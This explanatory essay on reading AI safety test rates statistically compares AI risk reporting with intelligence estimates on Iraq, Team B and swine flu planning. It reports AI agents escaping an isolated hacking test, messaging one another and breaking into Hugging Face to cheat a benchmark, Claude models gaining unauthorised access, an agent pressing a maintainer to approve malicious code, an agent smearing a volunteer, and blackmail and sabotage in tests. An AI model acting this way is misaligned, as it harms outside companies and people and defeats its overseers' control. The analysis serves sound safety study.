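| 100 | 3.0% | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 30 million | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10 million |

Twenty clean runs are therefore compatible with a behaviour that occurs in about 14% of runs. (The Wilson interval for the 20 clean runs in Anthropic's sabotage scenario went up to 16%, because a two-sided interval sets a stricter standard for its upper end.)

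A small sample can still show that a rate is below a high threshold. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* (Carter and Woolson, 2004) gives the example of a cancer drug that permanently damages the hearing of up to 31% of patients. If seven patients also take a protective treatment and none loses any hearing, doctors can be 90% confident that the rate with the treatment is below 31%. Similarly, if a model used to blackmail people in 96% of runs of a test, 20 runs without blackmail are ample evidence that the rate has fallen, but they can't show that it is below one in 1,000.

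The upper limit is easy to misread as an estimate. If someone reports after 20 clean runs that "the model may misbehave 14% of the time", the figure is alarming only because there were so few runs. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes the same problem in drug safety, where the rule of three can make a side effect that nobody saw in trials look more frequent than it is.

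The rule also assumes that the testers would have noticed the behaviour. When a trial reports finding no harm, *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises medical reviewers to ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for it, in how many patients and for how long. If a monitor catches only a share c of cases, the upper limit becomes roughly 3/(n × c).

OpenAI found no cases at the highest severity level. If its 30 million trajectories were independent and the monitor were perfect, the upper limit on the rate would be one in 10 million. If the monitor caught only 1% of such cases, the limit would be one in 100,000. An agent that was scheming would presumably try to hide it, so the monitor could catch a much smaller share of scheming cases than of file deletions. The trajectories also aren't fully independent, since many come from the same models working under similar instructions.

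### Forecasting rare behaviour

A company can't test a model on as many requests as it will eventually receive. Jones and colleagues therefore estimate the probability that the model gives a harmful answer to each request, to find signs of danger in requests that haven't yet produced any harm. A request that gets a harmful answer once in 1,000 tries on average will usually look safe in a single trial. Much of the risk comes from the few requests with the highest probabilities, and a larger set of requests will tend to include some with even higher probabilities.

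The researchers found that the highest probabilities grow fairly regularly as the number of requests increases. Suppose we write a probability as 10^(−k), so that 0.1% has k = 3 and 1% has k = 2. Their method assumes that k shrinks by the same factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. In this invented example, the factor is two-thirds.

| Number of requests | k for the worst request | Probability of a harmful answer |
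|---|---|---|
| 100 (measured) | 3 | 0.1% |
| 1,000 (measured) | 2 | 1% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 1.33 | 4.6% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 0.89 | 13% |

They fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set, and tried the method on requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 requests to forecast the risk from 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the true figure 86% of the time. That accuracy helps distinguish a negligible risk from a serious one, but a true probability of 1% could still come out as 0.1% or 10%. In forecasts of the worst request, the method was too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method based on the whole sample. Underestimates are the more dangerous error for a company deciding whether to release a model.

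A harmful answer can also become likely even if no request is especially bad. If each of 100,000 requests has a one in 50,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of getting at least one is about 86%.

The forecasts depend on future requests resembling the test requests. Attackers may change their methods after seeing what fails, and ordinary users may find new uses for a model. The ten highest probabilities can also vary a lot from one test set to another. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for up to 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested, so forecasts for billions of requests go well beyond their evidence.

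The researchers generated their misuse requests by telling a model to write requests for dangerous instructions. The results therefore apply to requests of that kind, and nobody can use them to calculate how often ChatGPT or Claude gives out such instructions across all conversations. The method extends P(H | s), the rate of harm within a setup, to many more attempts, but it doesn't supply P(s), the rate at which that setup occurs. A company could avoid this problem by sampling requests from its own past traffic, as the researchers suggest, if that traffic contains enough of the relevant requests.

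### Arguments for acting on a possibility

A company that learns of a new failure from a red team may have to act before it can measure how often the failure occurs in real use. Three arguments support acting on the possibility alone, and each has a serious objection.

The simplest argument treats the failure as a counterexample. If a company's claim that its model reliably avoids some behaviour were true, the model would avoid it in the tested situation too. It didn't, so the claim is false, whatever the rate in ordinary use. Anthropic's researchers defended the blackmail tests in much this way.

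Critics can reply that testers who search long enough will find almost any harm. Jones and colleagues similarly point out that optimising for a behaviour can turn up cases too rare ever to occur in practice. No company could release a model if a single counterexample were enough to block it.

The reply is effective against anyone who demands that a model never fail, but less so when the failure is frequent within the tested setup. A model that sabotages its team in 19 of 20 runs is unreliable in that situation, even if the testers had to search for it. One failure in 10,000 runs would refute only a much stronger claim, such as that the model never fails. Either result is a good reason to correct a false claim and look for the cause, which take fairly little effort. Withdrawing the model requires more evidence. Anthropic's view of the deployment risk depends on whether a similar setup could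 plausibly arise in real use and whether the model would behave the same way there.

The second argument is about severity. A precaution is worth its cost if it prevents more expected harm than it costs. Some harms would be so large that even a small chance of them means a large expected loss, so a precaution can be worthwhile at a low probability. If a precaution costs C and reduces the chance of a loss L by a fraction r, it pays for itself when the probability of the loss is above

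p* = C / (r × L).

Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and halves the yearly chance of a $100 billion disaster. The break-even probability p* is then one in 5,000 a year. Managers need enough evidence to judge whether the true probability is above or below p*, but they don't need a precise rate. Knowing only that the disaster is possible isn't enough, because its probability could be one in a trillion.

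The objection is that precautions have drawbacks, which people tend to overlook when a harm is frightening. A model that refuses all questions about hacking is less useful to the people who defend computer networks. If people treat the possible loss as unlimited, p* falls to zero and every precaution seems justified, even contradictory ones such as delaying a new model because it might cause a disaster and releasing it quickly because it might prevent one. The severity argument is therefore most convincing for precautions that are easy to reverse and whose drawbacks are small compared with the harm.

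The third argument is that the average rate is a poor guide to the danger of misuse. Someone who wants dangerous instructions will choose the request most likely to work and can keep trying, so their success depends on the model's worst answers. In the forecast above, the most effective of 100,000 requests succeeds 13% of the time. An attacker who finds it and tries it 20 times has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once, even if the average over all requests is one in a million.

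This is a good reason to ignore the average, but it doesn't remove the need for other probabilities. To decide how much to spend on a defence, a company must also consider how many attackers there are and how many could use the instructions. If nobody has measured these, people may invent them. Suppose an analyst guesses that 100 people a year will try to get the instructions and that 1% of those who succeed will cause harm. With a 94% success rate, that gives 0.94 harmful incidents a year. If both guesses could be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, the true figure could be anywhere from about 0.01 to 94. A reader who knows that the 94% came from a test may trust the 0.94 far too much.

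Anyone who accepts or rejects a precaution is in effect judging that the probability of harm is above or below the break-even point, even if they refuse to give a number. Estimates from experts who have done well on calibration questions are better than an analyst's guess, though still uncertain. A company can publish the break-even probability and explain why it thinks the actual probability is higher or lower. Others can then dispute its reasons without mistaking the figure for a measurement.

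The argument about attackers doesn't apply to most accidents. Few people want their email assistant to blackmail their boss, so the average rate is a sensible guide to that danger. The distinction between accidents and attacks is less clear for an agent that keeps working after its approved methods have failed, because it may try one method after another until it gets around a safeguard, much as an attacker would.

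### Incidents outside simulations

David Sacks, the critic of the blackmail study, told Fox Business in 2026 that a year after it, "we actually have not seen any examples of this behavior [blackmail] in the wild". Taken narrowly, the remark may well be right, but the lack of known cases is weaker evidence than it sounds. Nobody knows how many agents have been in a position like that of the model in the test, or what share of blackmail attempts would become public. If there had been 10,000 such agents and one attempt in 100 would have become public, then by the rule of three, a year without a known case would be compatible with blackmail in up to 3% of those situations.

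By the time Sacks spoke, an agent calling itself MJ Rathbun had already published the blog post about the matplotlib volunteer. Rathbun tried to damage the reputation of someone who had blocked its work, apparently on its own initiative. The post wasn't blackmail, because Rathbun made its accusations openly, after the volunteer's decision. But the incident refutes the broader claim that agents turn on people only in laboratory scenarios.

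In July 2026, OpenAI's agents did far more damage. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes how they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was testing several models on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access, but they left each other messages on a server that supplied software packages and used flaws in that server to reach the internet. On 10 July, one of them found and shared Hugging Face passwords that users had accidentally made public. Over the following days, agents ran their own code on dozens of the company's servers and obtained some private data.

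The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Of the tasks they discussed on the message board, 93% were among the 198 that none of OpenAI's models had ever solved. Most of the agents already had the answers they needed, but they kept going because they had read online that they would also have to show the intended solution. OpenAI's version of the test didn't check for that. Some agents refused to take part, and one called the activity "clearly unethical".

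The break-in shows that current agents can get out of an isolated test environment, work together without permission and attack a real company when no person has told them to. OpenAI calls it a "warning shot". OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and given them hacking tasks, so the break-in isn't an example of ordinary use. OpenAI later found that ChatGPT's normal instructions and software can reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym by a factor of more than 100. But OpenAI's account doesn't include the starting rate, and a 100-fold fall could be from 10% to 0.1% or from 0.1% to 0.001%.

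The break-in also shows the risk of relying on a clean record from a different population. Earlier that year, OpenAI had reported no cases of the highest severity in tens of millions of coding trajectories, all from staff using coding agents for their work. The break-in came from tests of models, including a new, unreleased one, and the monitors weren't running on those tests. The earlier count of zero may be accurate, but it provides no reassurance about the tests.

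### Why the incidents provide no rate

Like the incidents that people posted on X, the Rathbun case lacks a denominator. Drug regulators have the same problem with side effects that doctors and patients report voluntarily. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* mentions official guidance against using such reports to classify how common a side effect is.

It is also unclear whether to count the Hugging Face break-in as one incident or as a separate incident for every agent that took part. The agents shared discoveries and gave each other instructions, so their actions weren't independent. Hundreds of runs in which agents copy one another may provide little more evidence about frequency than a single run.

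Other incidents show how much a rate depends on the choice of denominator. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. In each case, the model was in an outside partner's test and had been told it was in a simulation without internet access, but a mistake had left it connected. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the cases. After finding the fourth, it searched about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

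Three cases in 141,000 is one in 47,000, and four in 481 million is about one in 120 million. Neither is a rate for ordinary use, because both searches covered test and training records rather than customers' sessions. The larger search does make it less likely that Anthropic overlooked a similar incident in those records.

In 2026, Britain's AI Security Institute reported that agents had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. One agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, created fake identities and pressed a real software maintainer to approve malicious code, but the maintainer refused. The 8% is a test rate. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and turned off the developers' filters against hacking, and some of its instructions contained mistakes. Nine of the 10 runs used Mythos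 5, so the rate also depends on how many of the 122 runs used that model.

Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, objects to describing such agents as "going rogue". "You ask an AI system to hack, and it hacks," she told Scientific American. She worries more about people who deliberately give capable agents the means to do harm. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, replies that the agents repeatedly took routes their operators hadn't authorised, and that this has now happened at several companies with strong financial reasons to prevent it. Mitchell's point is a good reason not to apply the 8% to ordinary use, but the behaviour is still worth taking seriously for the reasons Hobbhahn gives, especially as some agents broke the limits even when they could have completed the task properly.

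People can act on these incidents without settling that dispute. Ciaran Martin, the first head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, says the failure common to the recent cases was a lack of monitoring: "You just don't test without monitoring". OpenAI calculates that its current monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face's systems. The company now requires such monitoring for all training and tests in which its more capable models use tools. This requirement is easy to justify even if break-ins are very rare, because monitoring a test is a small burden compared with the harm from a break-in.

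More expensive measures are harder to justify without better evidence of how often the harm occurs. OpenAI paused some training of its newest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold, which it says caused significant costs and delays. Martin is wary of passing new laws after every incident and thinks better monitoring and clearer civil liability may be enough to deal with the immediate failures in testing.

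## How have intelligence analysts kept worst cases apart from estimates?

Governments often have to prepare for a danger before anyone knows how likely it is, so their intelligence analysts write worst cases as well as estimates. A worst case is the most harmful outcome worth planning for, while an estimate is what the analysts believe is true or expect to happen. Analysts keep the two apart with standard words for probability, rules for stating confidence, and labels on papers that argue for an unlikely view. Governments tightened several of these rules after the intelligence failures that preceded the 2003 war in Iraq.

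### Iraq's weapons

Lord Butler, a former head of the British civil service, led an official inquiry into Britain's part in those failures. In the Committee of Privy Counsellors' *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004), he and four colleagues compared the raw intelligence with the assessments that ministers read and with what the government told the public. The assessments came from the Joint Intelligence Committee (JIC), whose members include the heads of the intelligence agencies and senior officials.

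Butler's committee accepted that the JIC sometimes had good reason to assume the worst. Iraq had used chemical weapons before, and it would have been irresponsible to send troops into battle on the assumption that it no longer had any. But when the JIC carried a worst case into later papers without making clear that it was one, it created a risk of "worst case estimates, shorn of their caveats, becoming the 'prevailing wisdom'".

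A claim that Iraq had turned plague into a weapon lasted for 12 years.

| Date | What British analysts wrote about plague |
|---|---|
| November 1990 | A new source of "unestablished reliability" reports plague weapons, and no other evidence supports this |
| August 1993 | Iraq produced weapons containing plague |
| August 1995 | Iraq "probably" did |
| June 1996 | Iraq has "not yet admitted" to work on plague |
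| March 2002 | Iraq "possibly" has plague available |
| August 2002 | Plague is "probably available" (Defence Intelligence Staff, not the JIC) |

With war close in 1990, the government decided to inoculate its troops against plague because of this one informant. That was a sensible precaution, and the JIC stated how little evidence it had. Two more sources seemed to support the claim after the war, although inconsistencies gave analysts reason to doubt how much one of them and the first informant knew. United Nations inspectors didn't mention plague in their final report in 1999. Yet officials told Butler's committee that they couldn't exclude plague, because no new information had categorically ruled out the 1990 reports.

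By 1996, analysts took the lack of an Iraqi confession to plague work as a sign that Iraq was not being fully honest. Butler's committee warned that when analysts check a country's declarations against a worst case, the declarations will seem incomplete, which makes the country look dishonest and the worst case look right. Suspicion was reasonable because Iraq had lied about other weapons, but if it had never worked on plague, it had no way to say so and be believed.

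Butler's committee also found that underestimates influenced analysts' later assessments more than overestimates did. One such underestimate came to light after the 1991 war, when inspectors discovered that Iraq had been closer to a nuclear weapon than Western agencies had suspected.

### From the assessment to the dossier

On 9 September 2002, the JIC issued a secret paper on how Iraq might use chemical and biological weapons if attacked, to help with military planning. Officials drew heavily on it for a public dossier on Iraq, which the government published on 24 September. But they shortened the paper's judgements, ran separate points together and dropped warnings.

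| Subject | JIC assessments | Public dossier |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of the evidence | "Intelligence remains limited", and much of the paper rests on judgement | Intelligence "cannot tell us about everything" but gives "a fuller picture" |
| Speed of use | Munitions "could be" with units and ready to fire within 20 to 45 minutes | The military "are able to" deploy the weapons within 45 minutes |
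| Aluminium tubes that Iraq tried to buy | Usable in equipment for enriching uranium "with some modifications", but no definitive evidence of a nuclear purpose | Potentially usable for enriching uranium, with no definitive evidence of a nuclear purpose and no mention of modifications |

The 45-minute claim changed from a possibility to a statement of what Iraq's forces could do. The JIC's staff had concluded that their source was talking about moving battlefield munitions from forward stores to nearby units, for which 45 minutes is unremarkable. They left this out of both the dossier and the earlier document, and some newspapers took the claim to cover ballistic missiles.

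Butler's committee found no deliberate distortion, and no individual statement in the dossier that went beyond the JIC's judgements. The main fault was that readers couldn't tell how thin the evidence was. The government explained in the dossier that secrecy limited the detail it could publish, which may have led readers to assume it had stronger evidence. Tony Blair, the prime minister, then told Parliament that the intelligence picture was "extensive, detailed and authoritative".

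The secret papers had a milder form of the same fault. The JIC put its main conclusions, called key judgements, on the front page, but left its warnings about weak evidence in the body of the paper. Experienced readers would have found the warnings and allowed for them, but the public had only the dossier.

Better labels would have made the dossier sound less certain, but it would still have told the public that Iraq probably had chemical and biological weapons. Investigators found no significant stocks after the war. The JIC had become surer that Iraq had these weapons after receiving four new reports from three sources, but most of the informants in the first report assumed rather than knew that Iraq had chemical weapons. Even Hans Blix, the chief UN weapons inspector, privately suspected that Iraq still had banned items.

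Butler's committee recommended that the JIC state explicitly when a paper uses a worst case, and that anyone writing a later paper based on it do the same. The second requirement matters most for the plague claim, which first appeared with a proper warning. The committee also wanted the government to separate assessing evidence more clearly from arguing for a policy. The later Iraq Inquiry agreed that the government had been wrong to overlook the risk of combining the two in the dossier.

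### Standard words for probability

American analysts had been working on a related problem since the 1950s. In March 1951, the CIA's Office of National Estimates warned that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to run the office, took this to mean a chance of about 65%. Collins recounts in *Words of estimative probability* that Kent then asked the members of the board responsible for such estimates, who had agreed on the wording, what probability they had meant. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

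*Words of Estimative Probability* (Kent, 1964) describes an officer reporting on an aerial photograph. The officer says that it shows a new airfield in another country with a 10,000-foot runway, which is a fact, and that this is "almost certainly" a military airfield, which is a judgement with high odds. The officer then says "it is possible" that the country will make the airfield part of its system of strategic bomber bases. Listeners learn that nothing would prevent this, but not whether the officer expects it.

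Kent proposed five phrases with fixed meanings. "Almost certain" meant about 93%, "probable" about 75%, "chances about even" 50%, "probably not" about 30% and "almost certainly not" about 7%, each with a margin on either side. He kept "possible" off this scale and reserved it for important matters on which analysts could not give odds, so that they could call an event possible without appearing to estimate its likelihood. He objected to phrases such as "serious possibility" because they sound like odds but don't state any.

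Kent's colleagues did not adopt the scheme consistently. Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* reports a survey in which people largely agreed on what "probable" meant but often disagreed about other terms. In January 1976, the Defense Intelligence Agency went further and tried printing percentages in two of its main report series, according to *ICs Struggle to Express*.

The mistakes on Iraq led to firmer rules. America's estimate of October 2002 stated levels of confidence without explaining them, as the National Intelligence University notes. Congress passed a law in 2004 requiring reviewers to check whether analysts express uncertainty properly, and the intelligence agencies put this requirement into Directive 203 in 2007. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the agencies, issued the current version, *Analytic Standards*, in 2015.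 Analysts who express a likelihood in words must use the terms it lists or a matching set of synonyms.

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The directive separates likelihood, the chance that something will happen, from confidence, which is how good the analyst's basis is for judging that chance. Someone who has examined a fair coin can say with high confidence that it has a 50% chance of landing heads. An analyst with one doubtful source might judge an attack this year very unlikely but have low confidence in that judgement. A hurried reader could take "low confidence" to mean "improbable", when it means that the stated probability could easily be wrong. Analysts must therefore not put a confidence level and a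 likelihood in the same sentence.

ODNI also requires analysts to distinguish evidence from assumptions and to explain what would follow if an important assumption were wrong. If the JIC had done this in its planning paper, it would have said that some judgements assumed Iraq had the weapons, and explained what the military should conclude if Iraq didn't.

Analysts don't always use the scale. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (Friedman, Baker and colleagues, 2018) cites the January 2017 report on Russian interference in the American presidential election. The report included a guide to probability words but used none of them in its key judgements. It used "high" and "moderate" confidence instead, so readers had to guess how likely the analysts thought each judgement was.

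### Papers that argue for an unlikely view

Some analysts have the job of arguing against the main estimate. In devil's advocacy, an analyst makes the best case for a view that colleagues reject. In a "What if?" analysis, the analyst assumes that an event has happened and explains how it came about, as in a premortem. The US government's *Tradecraft Primer* (2009), a handbook of such techniques, advises analysts to set out the conventional view in any devil's advocacy paper and to label the paper clearly so that readers don't mistake it for the official position.

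The CIA set up the Red Cell, a permanent group for this kind of work, just after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Its papers carry a notice that the group's task is to provoke thought and offer an alternative viewpoint. In August 2010, WikiLeaks published a Red Cell memo about what would happen if foreigners came to see the United States as an "exporter of terrorism". A CIA spokesman reminded reporters that Red Cell papers are meant to provoke thought. A journalist with the whole memo could confirm this from its notice, but someone who had only heard that "a CIA paper" called America an exporter of terrorism would not have seen the notice.

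A label helps readers interpret a paper, but it gives no probability. ODNI asks analysts who discuss alternatives to address matters such as how likely each one is and what signs would make it more or less likely. This information would help a reader more than the label alone, but it is harder to supply because a "What if?" paper starts from the assumption that the event has happened.

### Team B

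A 1976 exercise tested how well a label works when people have political reasons to ignore it. Advisers to President Gerald Ford believed that the CIA was underestimating the Soviet nuclear threat. George H. W. Bush, then the CIA's director, agreed to give three panels of outsiders the same secret evidence as the agency's analysts. The panels became known as Team B and the CIA's analysts as Team A. One panel studied Soviet air defences and another the accuracy of Soviet missiles. The third, under the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, studied Soviet leaders' goals.

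The organisers filled Pipes's panel with people known to take a gloomier view than the official estimate. The panel concluded that Soviet leaders wanted superiority and thought they could fight and win a nuclear war, and it criticised the CIA for assuming that they thought like Americans. The panel had no evidence that the Soviet navy was using a system that could detect submarines without listening for them, but it suggested that the navy might have deployed one. British analysts later reasoned in much the same way about Iraqi plague.

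Accounts of the exercise reached newspapers before the end of the year. Opponents of arms control presented Team B's conclusions as a rival estimate that was more honest than the CIA's. Pipes and fellow panel member Paul Nitze also belonged to the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned for higher military spending.

The label failed even though the name "Team B" clearly marked the panel as the challenger. The organisers had picked pessimists and set up no matching panel of optimists, so they were likely to get a gloomy report whether or not the CIA was wrong. The panel's overall verdict was therefore weak evidence about the Soviet Union, although its particular arguments might still have been good. In 1978, a Senate committee criticised the narrow choice of members.

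Historians still dispute how good those arguments were. In her history of the exercise, *Killing Détente* (1998), Anne Hessing Cahn argues that Team B was wrong about nearly every weapon it examined. For example, the panel expected the Soviet Union to have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, more than twice the actual number. Pipes maintained that the panel's real subject was Soviet intentions, and that the CIA had neglected what Soviet officers wrote about nuclear war.

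It is also unclear how much the Team B exercise changed official thinking. The CIA's 1976 estimate was gloomier than earlier ones, but new evidence of Soviet missile building may explain the change. If so, Team B mattered mostly through its use in public debate.

### Testing a technique on analysts

Intelligence agencies adopted many of these methods without testing whether they work. In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested one of the best known, the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a grid with possible explanations as columns and pieces of evidence as rows, then marks how well each piece fits each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely, and evidence in favour doesn't affect the ranking.

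Fifty British analysts took part. Half had just learned the technique and had to use it, while the others worked however they liked. They all read about an invented region with four tribes, which made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They were also told how common 12 characteristics, such as being employed or speaking a certain language, were in each tribe, and which of these a captured man had. They then gave the probability that he belonged to each tribe. The researchers calculated the right answers as 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%, treating the characteristics as independent of one another within each tribe.

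The four probabilities should add up to 100%. On average they added up to 154% among the analysts without the technique and 177% among those using it. When the researchers asked only whether the man came from a friendly or a hostile tribe, the two probabilities added up to 98% and 95% respectively. Support theory predicts this unpacking effect, and professional analysts showed it even though they gave the four answers one after another on the same page.

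The technique made no statistically significant difference to these totals or to accuracy, and the differences that did appear favoured the analysts who hadn't used it. It helped analysts recognise which evidence was most useful, but this didn't improve their probabilities. Mandel and colleagues acknowledge that an artificial puzzle with exact figures is unlike most intelligence work, but they argue that a technique that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one.

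The researchers then corrected each analyst's four probabilities so that they totalled 100%. If the probabilities were 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, for example, they subtracted five points from each. This reduced the average error from 23 percentage points to 15. Averaging the corrected answers of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9.

Only part of the 61% improvement came from the analysts' knowledge. Averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount, because it pulls extreme answers towards the middle. Ignoring the evidence and giving each tribe 25% would have produced an average error of 13.5 points, which is lower than the typical analyst's error even after the first correction. The average of all 50 had a smaller error than this. Averaging also made the ranking of the tribes more accurate, which it could not do for random answers.

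The experiment suggests that a careful format does not reliably produce sound probabilities. A team that lists four ways for an AI system to fail and estimates the probability of each separately could make the same mistake as these analysts. The team can quickly check whether the four probabilities add up to more than 100%, but such a total shows an error only if no two of the failures can happen together.

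### What precise numbers add

Many analysts avoid numbers because they fear that a figure such as 63% will make them seem to know more than they do. But vague words can also mislead. Before the failed invasion of Cuba in 1961, American military chiefs privately put its chance of success at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that it had "a fair chance". Kennedy took this to mean that the odds were good.

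Friedman and colleagues measured how much accuracy forecasters lose when they are less precise. They used 888,328 forecasts from the IARPA contest in which Mellers and colleagues had tested scenario training. They rounded each forecast to the middle of a band and calculated how much worse the Brier scores became. With three equal bands, for example, every forecast above 67% became 83.3%. The table shows the average increase in error for all forecasters and for "superforecasters", the top 2% of performers.

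| Way of stating probability | All forecasters | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 203's seven bands | 0.7% | 6.1% |
| Seven equal bands | 1.9% | 40.4% |
| Three confidence levels | 11.8% | 236.1% |
| Two bands, as in "we judge that it will" or "won't" | 31.4% | 562.0% |

The superforecasters' percentage increases are so large partly because their original errors were tiny and a few questions raised the averages. Their median increase with three confidence levels was 54.7%. Still, rounding destroyed detail in their forecasts. Most other forecasters lost very little with the directive's seven bands, so they gained more from moving beyond two or three levels than from using exact percentages.

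Rounding to equal bands reduced the superforecasters' accuracy more than rounding to the directive's bands, probably because equal bands are wider at very low and very high probabilities. The lowest equal band runs from 0% to about 14%, so a forecast of 1% is rounded to 7%. The directive's lowest band stops at 5%, so the same forecast is rounded to about 3%. This difference matters for worst cases, which often have low probabilities.

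The researchers did the rounding themselves and didn't test how people interpret verbal terms, so the real loss from a phrase like "a fair chance" could be greater. The forecasts were also about events that were settled an average of 76 days later, so they provide little evidence about the value of precise numbers for dangers that are decades away or have never occurred.

### The reasonable worst case for swine flu

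Emergency planners face the same problem when they publish a worst case. In July 2009, early in the swine flu pandemic, England's chief medical officer gave a planning range of 3,100 to 65,000 possible deaths in Britain. The higher figure was the "reasonable worst case", which assumed that 30% of the population would fall ill and that 0.35% of those people would die. Newspapers led with the warning that swine flu could kill 65,000, which was correct, but that figure was the top of a very wide range.

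The outbreak killed 457 people. The Independent's *Swine flu outbreak cost UK £1.2bn*, published the following year, reported that the warnings of 65,000 deaths had "proved far too pessimistic". This treats the worst case as a forecast that failed. A worst case is bad if its assumptions were unreasonable when planners made them, and a mild outbreak doesn't show whether they were. Planners who prepare for events that each have a 2% chance of happening should expect 49 out of 50 not to happen.

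The government had a still higher worst case of 750,000 deaths in its general plan for pandemics. According to a planning text released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), this number is based on half the population falling ill and 2.5% of those people dying. The text warns that combining these two rates can mislead, because they are relatively unlikely to both be high. As an invented example, if each high rate had a 10% chance and the two were independent, the chance of both would be 1%.

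Deirdre Hine, a physician who led the official review of the response, took no position on the right number. Her report, *The 2009 influenza pandemic* (2010), recommended that the government's chief scientific adviser set up a group to review how officials calculate planning scenarios. She also wrote that ministers would need to consider whether to pay for the capacity to cope with the full worst case. To decide this sensibly, they need to know how likely that case is as well as how many people would die, since a 1% chance of 750,000 deaths may justify much less spending than a 20% chance. According to the government's *Publication of independent review into the response to the 2009 swine flu* (2011), Hine's 28 recommendations were also meant to improve scientific advice and communication with the public.

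### How far the comparison with AI goes

An AI company's caveats can get lost the way the JIC's did. The JIC wrote a planning paper that assumed the worst, and other officials turned it into a general account of Iraq. Similarly, when Anthropic searched for prompts that would produce blackmail, other people turned the results into a general account of AI models. The JIC and Anthropic had both stated important limits, but had not put all of them where a hurried reader would look. The British government also had an interest in persuading people about Iraq as well as informing them, and Anthropic had the same interest regarding the risks of AI.

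JIC papers, however, had different readers from AI companies' reports. They went to a known list of ministers and officials, many of whom read such papers regularly and could question the people who wrote them. Intelligence agencies can also teach their regular readers what "very unlikely" means. An AI company publishes its report to everyone, including people who will see only one number from it. The worst loss of caveats over Iraq came when the government went from informing regular readers to informing the public, and an AI company faces the same danger as soon as it publishes.

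A reader who doubts a newspaper's account of an AI test can often look up the published method the same day. The JIC's papers were secret, and the British public had to wait until July 2004, more than a year after the invasion, for Butler's committee to publish long extracts from them.

The probability words fit AI less well. Intelligence analysts mostly judge single questions, such as whether Iraq had chemical weapons in 2002, and "almost no chance" is a reassuring answer. AI risk is often about how frequently a harm happens over a huge number of sessions. The directive's lowest band starts at 1%, and a harm that occurs in 1% of conversations happens a million times a day on a service with 100 million conversations a day. OpenAI's measured rate of calculator hacking, about 35 in 100,000 conversations, is well below that band. To describe such a harm, an AI company needs to give the rate,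 the population it applies to, and how confident the company is in the measurement.

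## Which ways of reporting prevent the misreading?

Nobody appears to have tested whether any way of reporting stops readers from mistaking an AI test rate for a real-world rate. Some guidance comes from research on climate reports, where readers understand a probability word better when a number appears beside it, and on health news, where journalists rarely mention a limitation that the press release left out. The argument for other practices, such as reporting how hard testers searched for a failure, rests on how people have misread earlier AI results.

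### How AI risk reports state likelihood now

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which more than 100 experts wrote for governments, gives numbers mostly for things that people have counted. For example, it cites an estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly 490,000 people, show signs of an acute mental health crisis. The estimate is a share of a stated population, though it doesn't show that ChatGPT caused any of the crises.

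The experts don't estimate how likely the largest dangers are. They report that opinions differ widely on the likelihood of loss of control, in which AI systems act outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. They call it plausible that AI progress will slow by 2030, continue at its current pace or speed up dramatically, but they don't give odds for any of these. This is honest, but it doesn't help a reader decide which to prepare for.

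The report also says that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025 because tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. "Could not rule out" is an even weaker claim than "can", but a hurried reader could easily think the tests had found such help.

Anthropic rates risks in words. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) concluded that there was a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of the company's models acting on their own in ways that contribute substantially to a later catastrophe. The qualification is part of the rating, so it is hard to quote one without the other. But the phrase could mean one in 100 or one in a million. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) quotes Anthropic's similarly vague explanation that the models "do not pose a significant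 risk" of actions that "contribute significantly" to catastrophe.

In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". Misalignment means a model pursues aims its developers didn't intend. The company noted that the evidence could still plausibly support "very low". Readers who see only the change in wording can tell that Anthropic is more worried, but not whether it thinks the risk is slightly higher or ten times as high.

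METR reviewed that rating in October 2026. Its best guess was that "low" was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. But it called the evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and it wasn't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. These are separate judgements about likelihood and confidence. A journalist could truthfully write either "METR agrees that the risk is low" or "METR finds Anthropic's evidence inadequate", and the two articles would give readers opposite impressions.

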